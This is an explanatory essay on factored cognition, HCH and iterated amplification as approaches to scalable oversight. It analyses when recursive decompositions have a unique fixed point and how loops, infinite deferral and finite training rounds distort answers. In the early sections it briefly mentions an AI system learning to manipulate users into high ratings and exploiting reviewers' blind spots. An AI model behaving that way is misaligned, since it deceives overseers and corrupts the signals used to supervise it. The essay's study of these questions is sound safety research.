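# Factored cognition and strict decomposition: can human decompositions avoid loops and infinite deferral?

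## What is factored cognition, and why must its questions come to an end?

Factored cognition is a method of answering a hard question by splitting it into smaller, mostly independent subquestions, splitting those again where necessary, and combining the answers. *Factored Cognition*, a project page by the non-profit research organisation Ought, introduces the method with a thought experiment. A person has 15 minutes and a computer, and can hand up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves. Each copy also has 15 minutes, but runs so fast that its answer arrives at once. The person can therefore draw on 25 hours of their own work in 15 minutes. If each copy can call on 100 more, the next layer adds 2,500 hours, still without any copy needing to understand the whole problem.

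Most of the interest in factored cognition comes from AI safety, where researchers want to supervise AI systems on work that the supervisors cannot judge unaided. They call this problem scalable oversight, and several of the best-known proposals for solving it depend on splitting the work into parts. All of them need the splitting to stop eventually, but breaking a question into parts does not guarantee that it will.

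### Supervising work that nobody can judge

Training a machine-learning system requires a training signal, which is a way to tell how well the system did. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposes having two AI systems argue before a human judge, ranks tasks by how hard that signal is to get. People can classify images themselves, so a system can learn this task by imitating them. They can't steer an unfamiliar robot body through a backflip, but they can recognize a good backflip and reward the system for it. On harder tasks, the flaws in an answer are too subtle for people to notice without help, so they can neither demonstrate the task nor judge the result on their own.

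*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes such tasks as "beyond human scale" and gives economic policy and the security of a large computer network as examples. The obvious substitutes for human judgement work poorly. Developers could wait to see how things turn out, but if the task is designing a transit system, each data point takes ten years. They could reward something easier to measure, such as users' reported satisfaction, but a system that optimises hard enough may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

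The problem has become more pressing since 2018. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). The paper argues that the volume of code threatens to overwhelm human reviewers long before the code becomes too difficult for experts to understand. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, focuses mainly on tasks that are difficult to judge. For example, a reviewer might have to decide how much an AI agent's experiment on one model reveals about whether the next model is pursuing a hidden goal. The paper argues that human judgement on such tasks is systematically flawed, so training an agent on reviewers' approval teaches it to make the mistakes they miss.

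They see two options. One is to train on easier tasks and hope that the skill carries over. The other is to split the hard task into parts that people can judge. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) states that the second option assumes a person can identify the smaller components of a given piece of a task and can do very small instances alone. For example, someone defending a network might consider attacks on the servers and attacks on the routers separately, then ask how the two could interact. After many more splits, someone has to judge whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

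A holiday shows the same pattern on a domestic scale. Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, used the example when she explained the idea to Filan on his podcast AXRP in 2021. "Where should I go on holiday?" leads to a first level of subquestions:

- Which climates do I like?
- How much are flights to the places I have in mind?
- Will my passport be ready?

The passport question probably needs to be split again. When will the new passport arrive by ordinary post? Is there a faster service, and how long does it take? Somebody can look these up without asking anyone else, so they are base cases, where the splitting stops. Whoever is answering the passport question then combines the answers. Ordinary renewal is too slow, but the faster service takes two weeks and the trip is a month away, so both destinations are still possible. The person answering the original question considers this along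 with the fares and the weather, and picks Bali or Alaska.

Whoever combines the answers has to decide how much extra fare a warm beach is worth, which is a matter of taste. Christiano and colleagues make the same point about comparing two transit designs, where the person at the top decides which risks are acceptable and how to count the benefits. The AI system is supposed to learn those values from how people combine answers, since nobody has written them down as a formula.

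### HCH and the models that approximate it

*Humans Consulting HCH* (2018) gives the usual way to define precisely how good the answers would be if the supply of copies never ran out. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote it in January 2016 and reposted it on the forum LessWrong in November 2018. In it, a man called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he could consult the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano named this arrangement HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH", and offered it as the best precise account he had of "a human's enlightened judgment".

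Nobody can build HCH, because it requires an unlimited number of copies of one person. As one commenter on the post pointed out, it also requires time to stand still for each copy while the copies below it work. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* treats HCH as the limit of a more practical procedure, which takes a task and a number *n* and calls on a human worker at most *n* times. HCH is the case where *n* has no bound. Anyone who wants to run the procedure has to specify what it does when *n* is finite.

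Amplification and distillation train a model to stand in for the people who would otherwise answer subquestions. In amplification, a person consults the current model on subquestions, so that the two together give better answers than the model gives alone. Distillation then trains the model to produce those better answers directly, and the improved model serves as the assistant in the next round of amplification.

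Ajeya Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018) writes the loop as one line of pseudocode, `A <- Distill(Amplify(H, A))`, where *H* is the human and *A* the model. Her example is a personal assistant. The human gives one copy of the model the client's meeting schedule, another the lunch order and another the household budget, then uses all the results to make decisions. Distillation usually loses a little of what amplification gained. According to Chi Nguyen's *My Understanding of Paul Christiano’s Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020), a round is worth running only if the gain exceeds the loss.

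The process can start with a model that answers at random. Its help is useless at first, so the person answers the questions they can manage alone, and the model learns to copy those simple answers. The person can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into simple ones that the model already handles. In her interview with Filan, Barnes described this as imitating an ever deeper tree: first one person doing little tasks, then a person with a layer of assistants, then whatever that larger team could do with assistants of its own.

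Christiano and colleagues tried this on five toy problems, one of which shows how a decomposition can end. The model sees a shuffle σ of up to 64 items and must say where item *x* lands after *k* applications, where *k* is below 64. Applying a shuffle 2*k* times is the same as applying it *k* times and then *k* more, or σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)), with one extra application when the number is odd. Each split roughly halves the exponent, so even 63 comes down to 1 in five steps. A question about a single application is a base case, which the system answers directly from the data. On all five problems, the model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers.

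However, the "human" in these experiments was a hand-written algorithm. Its programmers chose problems they knew how to split, and they say the results provide no evidence about whether people can split interesting real-world tasks.

### Where does the recursion stop?

In the comments on the 2018 repost of paulfchristiano's post, Richard Kennaway asked how the recursion ends. If the real Hugh answers a question by asking the machine, then a perfectly simulated Hugh must ask the machine too, and so must the next one down. If the real Hugh does not ask, the machine is never used. If the chain does stop at the *n*th Hugh, what lets him answer when the Hugh just above him could not? Does he know that he is the *n*th? And if all the others only relay his answer, what do they add?

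A reader who posts as Vaniver replied that some strategies do fail in this way. If Hugh passes the question on unchanged, he creates an infinite chain of copies, none of which does any work. But he could instead answer the questions he can and divide those that are too complicated, asking the machine about each part separately. In Vaniver's example, Hugh cannot prove a mathematical conjecture, but he could if he had lemmas A, B and C, so he asks for each. The copy who receives A is also stuck and asks for three smaller lemmas. The copy who receives the first of those sees how to prove it and returns the proof to the copy who asked.

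This resolves most of Kennaway's puzzle. His dilemma arises only if every Hugh faces the same question. If the questions differ, the copies can all follow the same rule and still behave differently, because some of them receive questions they can answer, and no Hugh needs to know his place in the line.

A person can follow Vaniver's rule, dividing every question that seems too complicated, and still produce parts as hard as the original. In his next comment, Kennaway added the missing condition that Hugh must ask the machine only questions that are "smaller" than his own "in some well-ordered sense", and do the rest of the work himself. In a well-ordered collection, every group of questions has a smallest member, so a chain of ever smaller questions must end. Shrinking alone would not be enough, since the sequence a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on shrinks forever. A decomposition that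 meets Kennaway's condition is called strict. Christiano acknowledged in the thread that without well-founded queries (ones with no endless descent), his definition does not determine a single HCH.

Arithmetic meets the condition easily. One of Ought's examples is 351 × 5019, with 300 × 5019 as a subquestion. That leaves 51 × 5019, which splits into 50 × 5019 and 1 × 5019. The number of non-zero digits in the first factor falls with each split, and it cannot fall below one. The second factor can be split the same way. It is much less clear what to count for a holiday or a safety assessment. Bowkis and colleagues describe a similar, practical requirement. They write that some subtasks will still call for difficult judgement, and that decomposition helps as long as people can judge each subtask more reliably than the whole. They leave open how far that holds for alignment research.

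Kennaway doubted that meeting his condition would achieve much. He argued that the machine helps only if it simulates Hugh faster than Hugh can think, and that even then Hugh just gets the answer he would have reached unaided, sooner. That seems right, but speed matters a lot here, because Hugh cannot in practice reach an answer alone if it would take him several centuries. The copies in Ought's thought experiment are also no cleverer than the original, yet two layers of them do more than a working year of thinking in 15 minutes.

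Questions can fail to end in two ways, which call for different remedies. In a loop, the chain comes back to a question already asked. "Which week should we travel?" leads to "Which place should we choose?", because flight prices depend on the destination, and that leads back to "Which week should we travel?", because the choice of place depends on the weather that week. Vaniver's tower, where Hugh passes on the question unchanged, is the shortest possible loop. In infinite deferral, every question is new and none of them gets a direct answer. "Should I do more research before booking?" leads to "Would more research be worth the time?", which leads to "Is it worth the time to find that out?" Each question is about the one before it, and the series can continue forever.

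Vaniver suggested that Hugh could send a record of all the previous questions along with each new one. A copy who finds his own question in the record knows he is in a loop and can report that he made no progress. The record is much less useful for detecting infinite deferral, because it only gets longer, and a chain with a long record may still be close to finishing. Hugh can limit the number of steps, but then he cuts the chain off without knowing whether it would have finished.

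Whether the questions end matters to overseers because HCH often serves as the standard for judging other systems. Abram Demski's *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* describes it as a potential "gold standard", a definition of what it means to give very good answers to questions. On this view, an overseer can trust a trained model to the extent that its answers approximate HCH's. If the questions loop or continue forever, following the tree down never produces HCH's answer, and an overseer with a proof that the model approximates HCH would still not know what it is approximating.

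This would be hard to notice in the trained model, because it returns an answer to any question. One of the toy problems that Christiano and colleagues used has a loop written into it. Their algorithm for finding the first step on the shortest path from *x* to *y* in a network begins by asking that same question. It would never finish if it were run literally as a recursive procedure. The loop does no harm in training, because the current model answers the question with its latest guess. The algorithm then checks candidate steps against the actual links in the network and picks the more promising one, and the guesses improve from round to round. But an overseer asking about economic policy has nothing comparable to check the guesses against.

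## When does a set of recursive questions have exactly one set of answers?

Christiano defined HCH in terms of itself, the way a programmer writes a function that calls itself. *Domain Theory and Fixed-Point Semantics*, a textbook chapter on the meaning of computer programs, explains that such a definition is an equation, and the thing it defines is whatever solves the equation. The equation may have no solution, or several. In the chapter's examples, x = x² − 4x + 6 has two solutions, 2 and 3, x = x + 5 has none, and x = x²/x has infinitely many.

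Recursive functions vary in the same way. The chapter gives two that look almost alike:

- f(n) = 1 if n = 0, and otherwise f(n − 1)
- g(n) = 1 if n = 0, and otherwise g(n + 1)

Finding f(3) means asking for f(2), then f(1), then f(0), which is 1. The only solution is f = 1 for every whole number from zero up. Finding g(3) means asking for g(4), then g(5), and so on forever. The equation requires g(1), g(2), g(3) and so on to be equal, but they could all be 1, all be 7, or all be any other value. The base case at zero doesn't determine that value, because every chain that starts above zero moves away from it.

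### The fixed-point equation

HCH leads to the same kind of equation. Think of the machine as an enormous table, M, with one answer beside each question, and write M(q) for the answer beside question q. Write H(q, M) for the answer that Hugh gives to q when he can look things up in the table. He may consult it several times and let earlier answers guide his later questions. The machine should answer exactly as Hugh would, which means that

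M(q) = H(q, M) for every question q.

A table that satisfies this equation is a fixed point. If Hugh went through the whole table and worked out every entry again, using the table itself for help, he would change nothing. (The notation treats Hugh as perfectly consistent. If his answers vary with his mood, the table can list probabilities instead.)

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), by Evan Hubinger, describes amplification and distillation as training a model M to imitate Amp(M), a person who can consult M, so that in the limit M reaches "the fixed point of the Amp operator". This wording assumes that the operator has exactly one fixed point.

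### Why strict decomposition leaves one set of answers

The notation p ≺ q means "p is simpler than q". The order is well-founded if every non-empty collection of questions contains a minimal one, meaning that nothing else in the collection is simpler. This is equivalent to ruling out endless descent, because Hugh could keep picking simpler questions forever from a collection with no minimal member. Kennaway used the term "well-ordered", which is slightly stronger than Hugh needs because it requires him to rank every pair of questions. A well-founded order can leave "Which climates do I like?" and "Will my passport be ready?" unranked.

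If Hugh decomposes strictly, he looks up only questions simpler than q, whatever the table contains. So any two tables that agree on those simpler questions lead him to the same answer to q.

We can show that a solution exists by filling in the table from the bottom. Hugh has to answer the minimal questions directly, since there is nothing simpler to ask. We enter those answers, then move on to the questions that depend only on existing entries, and so on. Every question gets an entry this way, because if some didn't, one of them would be minimal among those without entries. Every simpler question would already have an entry, so Hugh could have answered that one too.

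The equation has only one solution. Suppose two different tables, M₁ and M₂, both satisfy it, and let q be a minimal question on which they differ. The tables agree on every question simpler than q, and Hugh consults only those answers when he answers q, so H(q, M₁) = H(q, M₂). But M₁(q) = H(q, M₁) and M₂(q) = H(q, M₂), so M₁(q) = M₂(q). This contradicts the choice of q, so the two tables must be the same.

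*Theory Wellfounded_More*, a short file for the proof checker Isabelle, contains a machine-checked version of this argument. The proof also assumes that the order is well-founded and that the answer to each question depends only on the answers to simpler ones. A second proof in the file shows that the only solution is the one built by recursion.

Neither half of the argument depends on Hugh being clever or honest. If he makes the same arithmetic mistake every time, the only fixed point contains that mistake. Every chain ends, but the argument doesn't limit its length, so some chains may take a thousand steps and others a billion.

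### Settling one question at a time

A real person won't follow a strict order on every possible question, but he may not have to. Running the recursion literally on a single question q, with a new copy of Hugh for each subquestion, produces a tree with q at the top. If the tree is finite, every fixed point gives the same answer to q.

The proof starts at the ends of the branches, where a copy answers without consulting anything, and works upwards. Such a copy's answer is settled, meaning that it is the same in every fixed point. If a copy's subquestions all have settled answers, his own answer is settled too. His first subquestion is the same in every fixed point, because he has not looked anything up yet. He therefore gets the same reply each time, so his second subquestion is also the same, and so on until he answers. Repeating this step eventually shows that the answer to q is settled.

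This requires less discipline from Hugh than the full theorem does. He can start a loop in some cases, such as when the machine tells him that two and two make five, as long as those cases never arise while he is working out the answer to q.

It also follows that a loop affects only the questions that depend on it. In the holiday example, "Which week should we travel?" and "Which place should we choose?" depend on each other, so "Where should I go on holiday?" may not have exactly one answer if it relies on them. "Will my passport be ready?" still does, because it depends only on a couple of delivery times that somebody can look up. If some unrelated question has no consistent answer, no complete table exists, but there is still exactly one table for the passport question and the questions below it.

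Theorists can avoid the problem by defining the decomposition as a finite tree. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), a theoretical paper on debate between AI systems, considers problems with a decomposition tree of given depth and width. At each step, a fixed rule combines the answers to the subproblems and returns the right answer if they are all right. Each split leaves one fewer level, so the answer is determined. The tree may still be far too large to inspect. With five subproblems per problem and ten levels, it has almost ten million end points, and a good debate has to avoid checking most of them.

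### What loops and endless chains allow

If Hugh passes a question on unchanged, the equation becomes M(q) = M(q), which every answer satisfies. "Paris" is then a consistent reply to any question. The sentence "This sentence is true", which philosophers call the truth-teller, follows the same pattern. Saul Kripke's theory of truth also uses fixed points, and the logician Melvin Fitting explains that the truth-teller is true in some of them, false in others and without a truth value in the rest.

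Other loops leave only a few possibilities. Suppose Hugh picks the best week for whichever place the machine names, and the best place for whichever week it names. For Bali he would choose May, when fares are low, and in May he would choose Bali, because Alaska is still cold. For Alaska he would choose July, and in July he would choose Alaska, because fares to Bali have doubled. "Bali in May" and "Alaska in July" are both consistent, and he might much prefer one to the other, but he never compares them because each question fixes either the place or the week. He could compare them by listing the combinations and asking about each one separately, which would also remove the loop.

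False answers can support each other in the same way. In 2020 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gave an arithmetical example while discussing market making, another proposal for supervising AI. Suppose the machine's answer to 8 − 5 is 2. Hugh checks it by asking for 2 + 5, and the machine answers 8. A copy checks that answer by asking for 8 − 5, and the machine answers 2. Both checks succeed even though both answers are wrong. Anyone would notice the error with such small numbers, but Shah asked his readers to imagine much longer equations, where a person can follow the algebra linking two equations but can't tell whether either is true.

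A strict method of adding would expose the error. Hugh can find 2 + 5 by asking for 2 + 4 and adding one. The copy who gets 2 + 4 asks for 2 + 3, and so on down to 2 + 0, which anyone can answer. Because the second number falls by one each time, this method has only one fixed point, in which 2 + 5 is 7.

A loop may also have no consistent answer. Suppose Hugh answers a yes-or-no question by asking the machine the same question and saying the opposite. If the table has "yes", he says "no", and if it has "no", he says "yes", so neither entry matches his answer.

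The difficulty disappears if the machine can answer at random. If it says "yes" with probability p, then Hugh says "yes" with probability 1 − p, and the two match when p is one half. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, used this idea for programs that predict one another. Their oracle answers questions of the form "Is the probability that this program returns 1 greater than p?", even when the program itself consults the oracle. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer randomly. They consider a program that asks the oracle whether it is more likely than not to return 1, then returns the opposite of the answer. An oracle that answers "yes" half the time is consistent with this program. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) analyzes the same kind of program and concludes that a valid oracle must answer with a probability of exactly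 one half. The question therefore has a single consistent answer, but that answer is random and gives the asker no useful information.

A graph shows why randomness helps. The machine's probability of saying "yes" runs along the bottom of a square, and Hugh's runs up the side. If small changes in the machine's probability make only small changes in Hugh's, his behaviour is an unbroken line from the left edge of the square to the right. That line must meet the diagonal, where the two probabilities are equal, and every meeting point is a fixed point. If Hugh says the opposite of what the machine says, his line falls from the top left corner to the bottom right and crosses the diagonal once, in the middle. If he passes the question on, his line is the diagonal itself, so every point on it is a fixed point. A general theorem extends the guarantee of at least one fixed point from one question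 to many.

The theorem guarantees at least one fixed point, but there may be more. *Reasoning on the Simplex* (2026) applies it to neural networks that reason by updating an internal state until it stops changing. The paper proposes confining the state to a region where the theorem holds, so that at least one stable state exists. Training then determines which one the network reaches. The paper's experiments also show that a network can stop without reaching a stable state, as an earlier model did on Sudoku puzzles.

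Endless chains cause similar problems without any loop. The function g had too many solutions, but a small change leaves none. Suppose each copy reports how many copies are below him by asking the next copy and adding one. If the chain never ends, no whole-number answers work. If the first copy said 1,000, the next would have to say 999, and the copy 1,001 places below the first would have to say minus one.

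The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) describes a similar chain that Yablo devised in 1985, which needs only "true" and "untrue". It is an endless list of sentences, each stating that all the later ones are untrue. If one of them is true, then every sentence after it is untrue. But then the next sentence correctly states that all the sentences after *it* are untrue, so it is both true and untrue. None of the sentences can therefore be true. But if they are all untrue, the first sentence is true, because all the later ones are untrue. Hugh could not build this list himself, because each copy would have to consult infinitely many others, whereas the copies who count one another need to ask only one question each.

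### A rule can refer to itself and still have one answer

Strict decomposition guarantees a single fixed point, but a set of questions can have one without it. Suppose Hugh estimates a quantity by asking the machine for the same estimate, halving its answer and adding 10. The question depends directly on itself, so the recursion never ends, but the only consistent answer is 20, the solution to x = x/2 + 10.

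Hugh's rule has exactly one solution because it pulls all answers closer together. If the machine outputs 100, he says 60. If he then hears 60, he says 40, and after that 30 and 25. Each step halves the distance to 20. There cannot be two solutions, because the rule would have to leave both unchanged while also halving the distance between them.

This reassurance is weaker than it may seem. None of the copies has looked at any evidence about the quantity. The answer of 20 comes only from Hugh's habit of halving and adding 10, and if he added 15 instead, it would be 30. The method is also hard to apply to questions that people answer in words, because there is no obvious distance between, for example, two pieces of advice about economic policy. An overseer would need a way to measure that distance, and a reason to think that the answers Hugh gives after reading two such pieces are always closer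 together than the pieces themselves.

### The universal answer

Some texts might make whoever reads them reproduce them. In the comments on paulfchristiano's HCH post, cousin_it imagined a "universal answer" that brainwashes the person using HCH into returning the same universal answer. If every entry in the table is that text, and Hugh always consults the table before he answers, then he reads the text and returns it, so the table is a fixed point. In cousin_it's other example, HCH is irrationally convinced that God exists but that nobody can communicate the proof.

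The second example seems more worrying to me as a model of real failures, because it needs no magic text.

Hugh has good reason to trust a copy of himself who reports a proof. But if each copy reports it only because the copy below did, none of them has seen a proof, even though each is behaving sensibly.

In reply to this worry, Christiano acknowledged that HCH is not unique unless the questions are well-founded. He wrote that if one of the possible solutions is bad, somebody has to rule it out, and that he would not count on a method "magically finding the answer".

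Strict decomposition rules out a universal answer that survives only by being copied. Hugh answers the base cases without consulting the machine, so he never reads the text there. The copies one level up read only those direct answers, and the same reasoning applies at each level up to the top. A copy could still compose the text himself, in which case it would be part of the only fixed point. Ruling out the copied answer also depends on Hugh following the rule on easy questions. If he routinely checks even 2 + 2 with the machine to be safe, he no longer has any base cases, and the universal answer becomes consistent again.

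Hubinger accepted the general point in 2020, in his exchange with Shah about market making. He wrote that amplification also needs people to split problems into parts that are actually smaller. Otherwise HCH can have several fixed points, and the training process, which in practice selects among them, could greatly influence the final result.

### What "simpler" has to mean

Useful subquestions are often longer than their parents, so "simpler" can't just mean "shorter", even though that definition would make every chain end (length in characters is a whole number) and the theorem would apply. For example, "How long does the faster renewal service take?" is longer than "Will my passport be ready?" but much easier to answer. Subquestions also need to include the relevant details, because each copy sees only his own question. If Hugh insisted on shorter questions, he might go from a precise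 question about a transit system to "Which plan is best?" and then to "What is best?", where the chain would end in a guess.

"Feels easier" has the opposite weakness, since it allows useful splits but may not form an order. Someone stuck on which week to travel may feel that choosing a place is easier, because he can look at pictures, while a copy stuck on the place may feel that choosing a week is easier, because there are only 52. Both impressions are reasonable, but together they create a loop in which each question is deferred to the other.

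Scoring every question on a single numerical scale prevents loops of this kind, but the scores can still fall forever. In *Micro-Act* (Huo, Li and colleagues, 2025), a language model compares what it already knows with retrieved documents, and splits the comparison into smaller ones when it is too complex. The paper argues that the splitting must stop because each split lowers a complexity score and the model stops once the score reaches a threshold. But with a threshold of 1, the score could go 2, 1.5, 1.25, 1.125 and so on without ever reaching 1. The argument would work if each split lowered the score by at least some fixed amount, or if the score were a count of words and each split removed at least one. The paper also sets a maximum number of turns, which does stop the process.

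Hugh also can't solve the problem by resolving to ask only questions whose chains end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a paradox about games, which Zwicker published in 1987, that carries over to questions. Let Q be the request "Choose any question whose chains all end, and ask it." Every chain from Q is one step longer than a chain that ends, so the chains from Q all end too. But then Q is one of the questions Hugh may choose. He can respond to Q by asking Q, his copy can do the same, and the chain never ends. To avoid this, Hugh needs an order fixed in advance, so that he can check whether a subquestion ranks below the question in front of him. This would stop him from asking Q in response to Q, because Q can't rank below itself.

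Such an order can be more flexible than a single countdown. Suppose Hugh is choosing among five destinations and tracks two numbers: how many places he still has to consider, and how many facts he still has to look up about the current one. Looking up a fact lowers the second number. Finishing with a place lowers the first, and the second may then jump from zero to forty because he has forty facts to look up about the next place. The process must still end, because the first number can fall only five times and the second can only count down between those falls.

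## What happens when amplification runs for only finitely many rounds?

Amplification does not fill in Hugh's table from the bottom, one level at a time. It starts with a complete table, M₀, and improves it in rounds. In each round Hugh answers every question with the help of the current table, and his answers form the next one:

Mᵣ₊₁(q) = H(q, Mᵣ) for every question q.

Amplification can start from any M₀. Christiano and colleagues began with a network that answered at random. In the comments on paulfchristiano's HCH post, Rafael Harth suggested starting from a prediction of what the person would say unaided. Because the rounds have to stop at some point, an overseer needs to know how much of the final table comes from Hugh and how much is left over from M₀.

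### Answers settle from the bottom up

The height of a question is the length of the longest chain of subquestions below it. A question that Hugh answers directly has height 0, a question that relies only on such questions has height 1, and so on. A question of height h has the right answer after h + 1 rounds, whatever M₀ contained. ("Right" here means the answer that every fixed point gives, which may still be false if Hugh reasons badly.)

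The proof is by induction on height. Hugh answers questions of height 0 without looking anything up, so his answers to them are right from the first round on. Suppose his answers to all questions of height less than h are right from round h on. Then from round h + 1 on, he gets only right replies when he works on a question of height h, so his answer to that question is also right.

In the strict method of adding, Hugh answers 2 + 0 directly and finds 2 + 5 by asking for 2 + 4 and adding one. Suppose M₀ answers every question with 100.

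| Round | 2 + 0 | 2 + 1 | 2 + 2 | 2 + 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M₀ | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 2 | 101 | 101 | 101 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 102 | 102 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 103 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 105 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 |

The answer to 2 + 5 gets worse for five rounds and becomes correct in the sixth. Someone watching only that answer would have stopped the process long before then. If M₀ had given 0 instead of 100, the answer after five rounds would have been 5, which looks far more plausible but depends just as much on M₀.

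We can also picture round r as a tree with r levels of people, in which the lowest level sends its questions to M₀. This is finite-depth amplification. If a chain of subquestions is longer than the tree is deep, M₀ answers the question at the point where the tree stops, and its answer can affect the final answer at the top.

One precaution is to let M₀ answer "?" to everything and have Hugh answer "?" whenever he receives one. Each round can then replace a "?" with an answer but can never change an existing answer, so an overseer who stops early gets a table with gaps instead of hidden guesses. The drawback is that one missing reply leaves every question above it in the decomposition with a "?", even where Hugh could have managed without that reply. For example, he might well be able to choose a holiday without knowing the fare to Alaska.

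Extra rounds help only if the chain of questions ends. In the same 2020 discussion as his sums about 8 − 5, Rohin Shah described a chain that loops. The first person must answer "What is 100 + 100?" with a budget of three. He asks a second person "What is 2 × 100?" with a budget of two, and the second asks a third "What is 100 + 100?" with a budget of one. The third can't ask anyone, so he guesses 150, and the other two pass his guess back up.

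Suppose the last person always guesses 150, whichever of the two questions reaches him. Then a budget of four and a budget of four million both give 150, because the extra people only pass his guess along. The last person corresponds to M₀ here, and his influence never fades because the loop has no base case from which right answers could spread up. The result can also alternate with the budget. If he guesses 150 for the sum but knows that 2 × 100 is 200, the person at the top gets 150 with every odd budget and 200 with every even one. Shah pointed out that people lower in the tree can fall into this kind of loop because they don't see what the people above them were asked.

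### Answers that never settle

When Hugh answers a yes-or-no question by asking the machine the same question and saying the opposite, his answer flips with each round. If M₀ answers "yes", round 1 gives "no" and round 2 gives "yes". After 100 rounds the answer is the same as M₀'s, and one more round reverses it.

That question has no consistent yes-or-no answer, so the flipping is expected. Oscillation can also happen when good answers exist. In the holiday example, "Bali in May" and "Alaska in July" are both consistent. Suppose M₀ has Bali for the place and July for the week. In the first round, Hugh picks the best place for July, which is Alaska, and the best week for Bali, which is in May. In the second, he picks the best place for May, which is Bali, and the best week for Alaska, which is in July. He alternates forever between Alaska in May, when it is still cold, and Bali in July, when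 fares are doubled, and never reaches either holiday he would be content with.

If the table is finite and Hugh is consistent, the rounds must eventually cycle. For example, a table of answers to ten yes-or-no questions can be filled in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. Each table determines the next, so some table must reappear within 1,024 rounds, and everything since its first appearance then repeats. A fixed point is a cycle of length one. The same argument applies to a table covering every question that fits in 10,000 characters of plain text. But the number of such questions has more than 20,000 digits, and the number of possible tables is far larger, so the first repeat may not come within a human lifetime.

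Mixing earlier rounds may damp the swings. Suppose each of Hugh's lookups goes at random to one of the last two tables instead of always to the newest. For the self-negating question, the chance of "yes" then goes from 100% to 0%, 50%, 75%, 37.5% and 43.75%, and settles at one half. The table becomes stable, but its answer to this question is a coin toss. In the holiday example, with the same unlucky start, the place and the week become two separate coin tosses, so half of the holidays are still mismatched. Mixing also doesn't correct the wrong answer to 100 + 100, because every round already gives 150.

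Christiano and colleagues used this kind of damping in their 2018 experiments, where a version of the model with weights averaged over roughly the last 1,000 training batches answered the subquestions. They reported that early tests suggested this made training more stable.

### What ten levels would cost

In a comment on the HCH post, cousin_it asked for the hardest problem that a limited version of HCH could solve. In his version, each person thinks for one day and can put ten queries to the next level, and there are ten levels. That takes 1 + 10 + 100 + … + 10⁹ people, or about 1.1 billion person-days (roughly three million years) of work. A billion of these people are on the bottom level and can't ask anyone. An eleventh level would add another ten billion person-days.

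Christiano guessed that this tree was "in the ballpark" of going from no calculus to general relativity, at least if people could use pointers, which let them refer to a long piece of work without copying it. He added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. One of them was cousin_it, who replied that a day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus. The thread ends with cousin_it asking Christiano to describe a typical day for people at different levels of the tree.

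I find the doubt more persuasive than the guess, even though three million years is a lot of work. Somebody near the top has one day to understand ten reports about curved space and combine them, and adding more people below him doesn't give him more time. Christiano could answer that nobody in the tree needs to be fluent, because each person could ask for the next small step and apply it mechanically. Nobody in the thread worked out whether ten levels leave room for steps that small.

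Distillation reduces the work needed to reach a given depth. Each extra level of a real tree multiplies the work by ten, but a trained model answers a subquestion directly, however deep the tree it stands for, so ten rounds of training take roughly ten times as much work as one. This reduction depends on the model learning the answers, and distillation replaces the exact tables of the induction proof with a network's approximations.

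### How amplification behaved in the 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested whether training could follow the induction in practice. Their "person" was a hand-written algorithm, and calling it for every training question would have defeated the purpose, since people are expensive. So they trained a second network to imitate it. Four processes ran side by side:

1. The algorithm answered sample questions with the model's help, and the system recorded each subquestion and final answer.
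2. The second network learned to predict those decisions.
3. The second network took over the algorithm's role and produced a much larger supply of answers, again with the model's help.
4. The model learned to give those answers directly.

The five tasks differ in how they split.

| Task | How the algorithm splits it | What it can look up directly | Calls to the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply a shuffle many times | Apply it half as many times, twice over | A single application | 7,000 |
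| Find a variable's value in a list of definitions | Find the two variables in its definition | The definitions, and a table for combining two values | 6,000 |
| Add up a function over a pattern such as `0**1*0` | Put 0 for the first star, then 1, and add the results | The function's value at one point | 10,000 |
| Find the label belonging to a tree in a forest | Find a point on the way to the label, then ask for that point's label | Neighbours and labels | 20,000 |
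| Find the distance between two points in a network | Find the first step, ask for the remaining distance and add one | The links | 24,000 |

Even 24,000 calls to the algorithm is far fewer than the tens of millions of examples needed to train on correct answers. The paper's explanation is that learning how to split a problem is much easier than learning to solve it. However, amplification needed about twice as much computation per question, because it had to generate its own targets.

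The first three tasks are strict because the number of applications halves in the first, each definition in the second refers only to earlier variables, and the number of stars falls by one in the third. The distance task includes the looping search for a first step, but wrong answers are unlikely to persist. If the model's steps led from x to z and back to x, the distance from x would have to be both one more and one less than the distance from z, which is impossible.

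The shuffle results illustrate the induction. Applying a shuffle two or three times requires only the data, so the amplified system answered those questions correctly almost immediately, and the model then learned to copy its answers. With exact tables, answers for 4 to 7 applications would be right after the second round, 8 to 15 after the third, and 32 to 63 after the fifth. Training blurred these rounds together, but each depth still improved after the one below it. The model always lagged behind the amplified system it was imitating. The amplified system did slightly worse at each depth than the model did one level down, because it needed several correct replies from the model at once.

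Two choices in the set-up helped the right answers to spread. The experimenters made sure that every subquestion had a reasonable chance of appearing as a training question. Without this, the model would never have learned some of the replies that the algorithm relied on. They also started with problems of size 8 and increased the size whenever the model matched at least 85% of its targets. Those targets came from the amplified system, so a high score didn't guarantee correct answers. The algorithm returned "?" when its replies were inconsistent or inconclusive. The experimenters excluded these cases from the score because a model can learn to predict "?" without learning the task.

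### What decides between consistent answers?

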